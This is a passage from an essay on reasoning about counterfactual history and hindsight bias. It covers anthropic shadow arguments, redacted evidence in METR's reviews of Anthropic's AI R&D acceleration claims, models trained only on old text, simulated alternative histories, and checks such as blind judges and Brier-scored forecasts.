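| Evidence | Rate it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survived all 11 periods | One in 11 | 281 |
| Given their survival, there was one eruption | 50% | 3.9 |
| Both together | One in 11 | 72 |

The anthropic shadow argument, as Thomas reads it, uses the middle row but leaves out the top one. If we include both rows, the record is a reasonable guide to the true rate.

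Thomas's reply depends on a principle he expects to be controversial, that we should match our beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers disagree because they think one's own existence is evidence about that number. Two years before Thomas's paper, Turchin (2022) defended the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* and suggested that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that small human actions could set it off. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, because it is hard to say what Jill knows about the volcanoes that Jack doesn't. The 19 to 1 figure therefore holds, provided that the five crises really were similar.

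Evidence that doesn't depend on survival avoids the dispute. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used Earth's fairly late formation compared with other planets as evidence that cosmic processes rarely destroy planets. If such destruction were common, most observers would be on planets that formed early. For political crises, a historian could look for orders, false alarms and equipment failures that show how close each crisis came to disaster. Surviving five crises by wide margins is better evidence of safety than surviving five by luck.

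### Gaps in the record

Governments and companies often keep secret the records that would show how close something came to going wrong. Outsiders also struggle to learn how much AI is speeding up research inside AI companies. METR has studied this question at Anthropic, including in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, draws on nonpublic evidence that includes a version of the report with five passages the public can't read.

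Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. METR is more believable when it agrees with Anthropic because it has also been willing to disagree, though readers still can't check its reasoning line by line. In a May review of the same part of the report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

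The redactions are only weak evidence about whether the acceleration was real. A company might remove a passage because it describes methods that rivals could copy, which would suggest a real acceleration, or because it contains an embarrassing result.

Hidden results can matter more than they seem to. Suppose a company ran ten experiments on whether AI speeds up its research and published four, of which three found a large speed-up. That is 75% of the published experiments, but the share across all ten could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on the six missing results. Collecting more press coverage of the four published experiments wouldn't narrow that range.

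Evaluators can at least describe the evidence that readers cannot see. METR lists the nonpublic evidence it considered in its review of Anthropic's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is even more helpful because it states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers then know whether the redacted information could change the conclusions, even without seeing it.

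Historians will have the same problem with the AI Act. Companies seldom announce the products they drop, so a public record of few cancellations is poor evidence that the Act caused few.

### Models that stop in the past

Large language models may offer a way round hindsight, since a model trained only on old text has no information about what came next. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) used it to study the common belief that people were more moral in the past. The study randomly assigned 240 participants to talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model, and to predict its judgements of morally contested situations. Afterwards, those who had used Talkie held this belief less strongly than those who had used GPT-5.5.

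This experiment measured how a model changed the views of people alive now. Yakura and colleagues stress that it can't establish what people in 1930 believed. Books and newspapers overrepresent people who could get into print, so a model trained on them does too. Talkie is also smaller and less capable than GPT-5.5, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff date.

The approach could still help with hindsight bias. Researchers could take a model trained only on text from before September 2024, show it SB 1047 and the letters for and against it, and ask how likely a veto was. Unlike the judgement of anyone who followed the news, the model's estimate would not be affected by the outcome, because its training text predates it. Instructing a current model to answer as if it were August 2024 is no substitute, because Yakura and colleagues report that such instructions don't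 reliably remove later knowledge. Even a model trained on old text can pick up later facts if its developers use modern material to train it for conversation.

A language model whose training data ends before an event can help to judge how predictable the event was, but working out what would have happened otherwise is harder. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) proposes using language models to simulate alternative histories of literature. Scholars might one day compare many simulated novels from worlds with and without James Joyce, for example. Wilkens's own experiments compared AI-generated fiction with human novels, and he leaves full counterfactual simulations to future work.

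Removing Joyce from the model is the hard part. Wilkens describes a project that erased most traces of Harry Potter from a model in about an hour of computing. In a later test of such methods, though, none made a model behave as if it had never learned the material. Deleting OpenAI would be harder still, since it would also mean removing Google's response to ChatGPT, the investment boom, and everything people wrote about AI as a result.

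Using simulated people also causes problems. Wilkens cites research in which two models identified what an experiment was testing in 53% of the cases examined. When the researchers applied stricter rules, including one that kept the simulated people unaware of the hypothesis, many effects reported by others did not appear.

Suppose these problems were solved, and someone built a simulator that reproduced AI development from 2022 to 2026 very well. They could then run it again with SB 1047 signed. They could check the run with the veto against recorded release dates, laws and investments, but they would have no record for the run with the signature, because that history never happened. Two simulators could match the real record equally well and still disagree about what would have followed if the bill had been signed, just as King and Zeng's formulas agree near the data and diverge further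 away.

If 800 of 1,000 simulator runs ended with later releases, the 80% would describe the simulator's behaviour, not the chance that the real law would have delayed releases. Wilkens regards such distributions as a new type of evidence for causal claims about history, but they seem more useful for finding possibilities that a historian has overlooked and can then test against documents.

### Checks on judgement

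People can reduce most of these errors with fairly simple precautions. One is to use judges who don't know the outcome. Researchers could ask lawyers in another country who had never heard of SB 1047 to read the bill and estimate how long it would delay an AI model's release. They would tell half of the lawyers beforehand that Newsom vetoed it. If the two groups gave very different answers, knowing about the veto would be affecting the estimates. For famous events, where such judges are scarce, researchers can change the names or use estimates that people wrote down at the time.

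Analysts should describe rival histories in equal detail. If they divide "Europe does better without the AI Act" into five scenarios, they should also divide "Europe does no better" into five, such as investors still preferring America or national governments passing stricter laws. They should then make all ten probabilities add up to 100%. The figures may still be wrong, but this stops one side from seeming more likely merely because someone described it more vividly.

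Before looking at the evidence, each side should also name a finding that would change its mind. A critic of markets might agree to be less confident if a well-funded public laboratory released a model that had failed a safety test. A critic of the AI Act might do the same if companies' internal plans showed that they had withheld products from Europe because of older laws. If a side can't name such a finding, its claim is probably too vague to test.

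Finally, people should turn their theories into dated forecasts that others can score. Suppose one analyst thinks American chip controls greatly slow Chinese AI, and gives a 70% chance that the best Chinese open-weight model will be more than six months behind the best public closed model at the end of 2027. A sceptic gives 20%. The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts, and lower scores are better. It squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

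| Result | Analyst who forecast 70% | Sceptic who forecast 20% |
|---|---|---|
| More than six months behind | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Six months behind or less | 0.49 | 0.04 |

One forecast proves little, because either analyst could be lucky, but a few dozen would start to show who understands the industry better. The scores test the general principles that each analyst uses to estimate what China would have built without the controls. They can't settle that question, since nobody will observe the answer. The analysts should agree beforehand on how to measure the gap, and on whether the forecast still counts if the United States lifts the controls, so that the loser can't claim to have been almost right.
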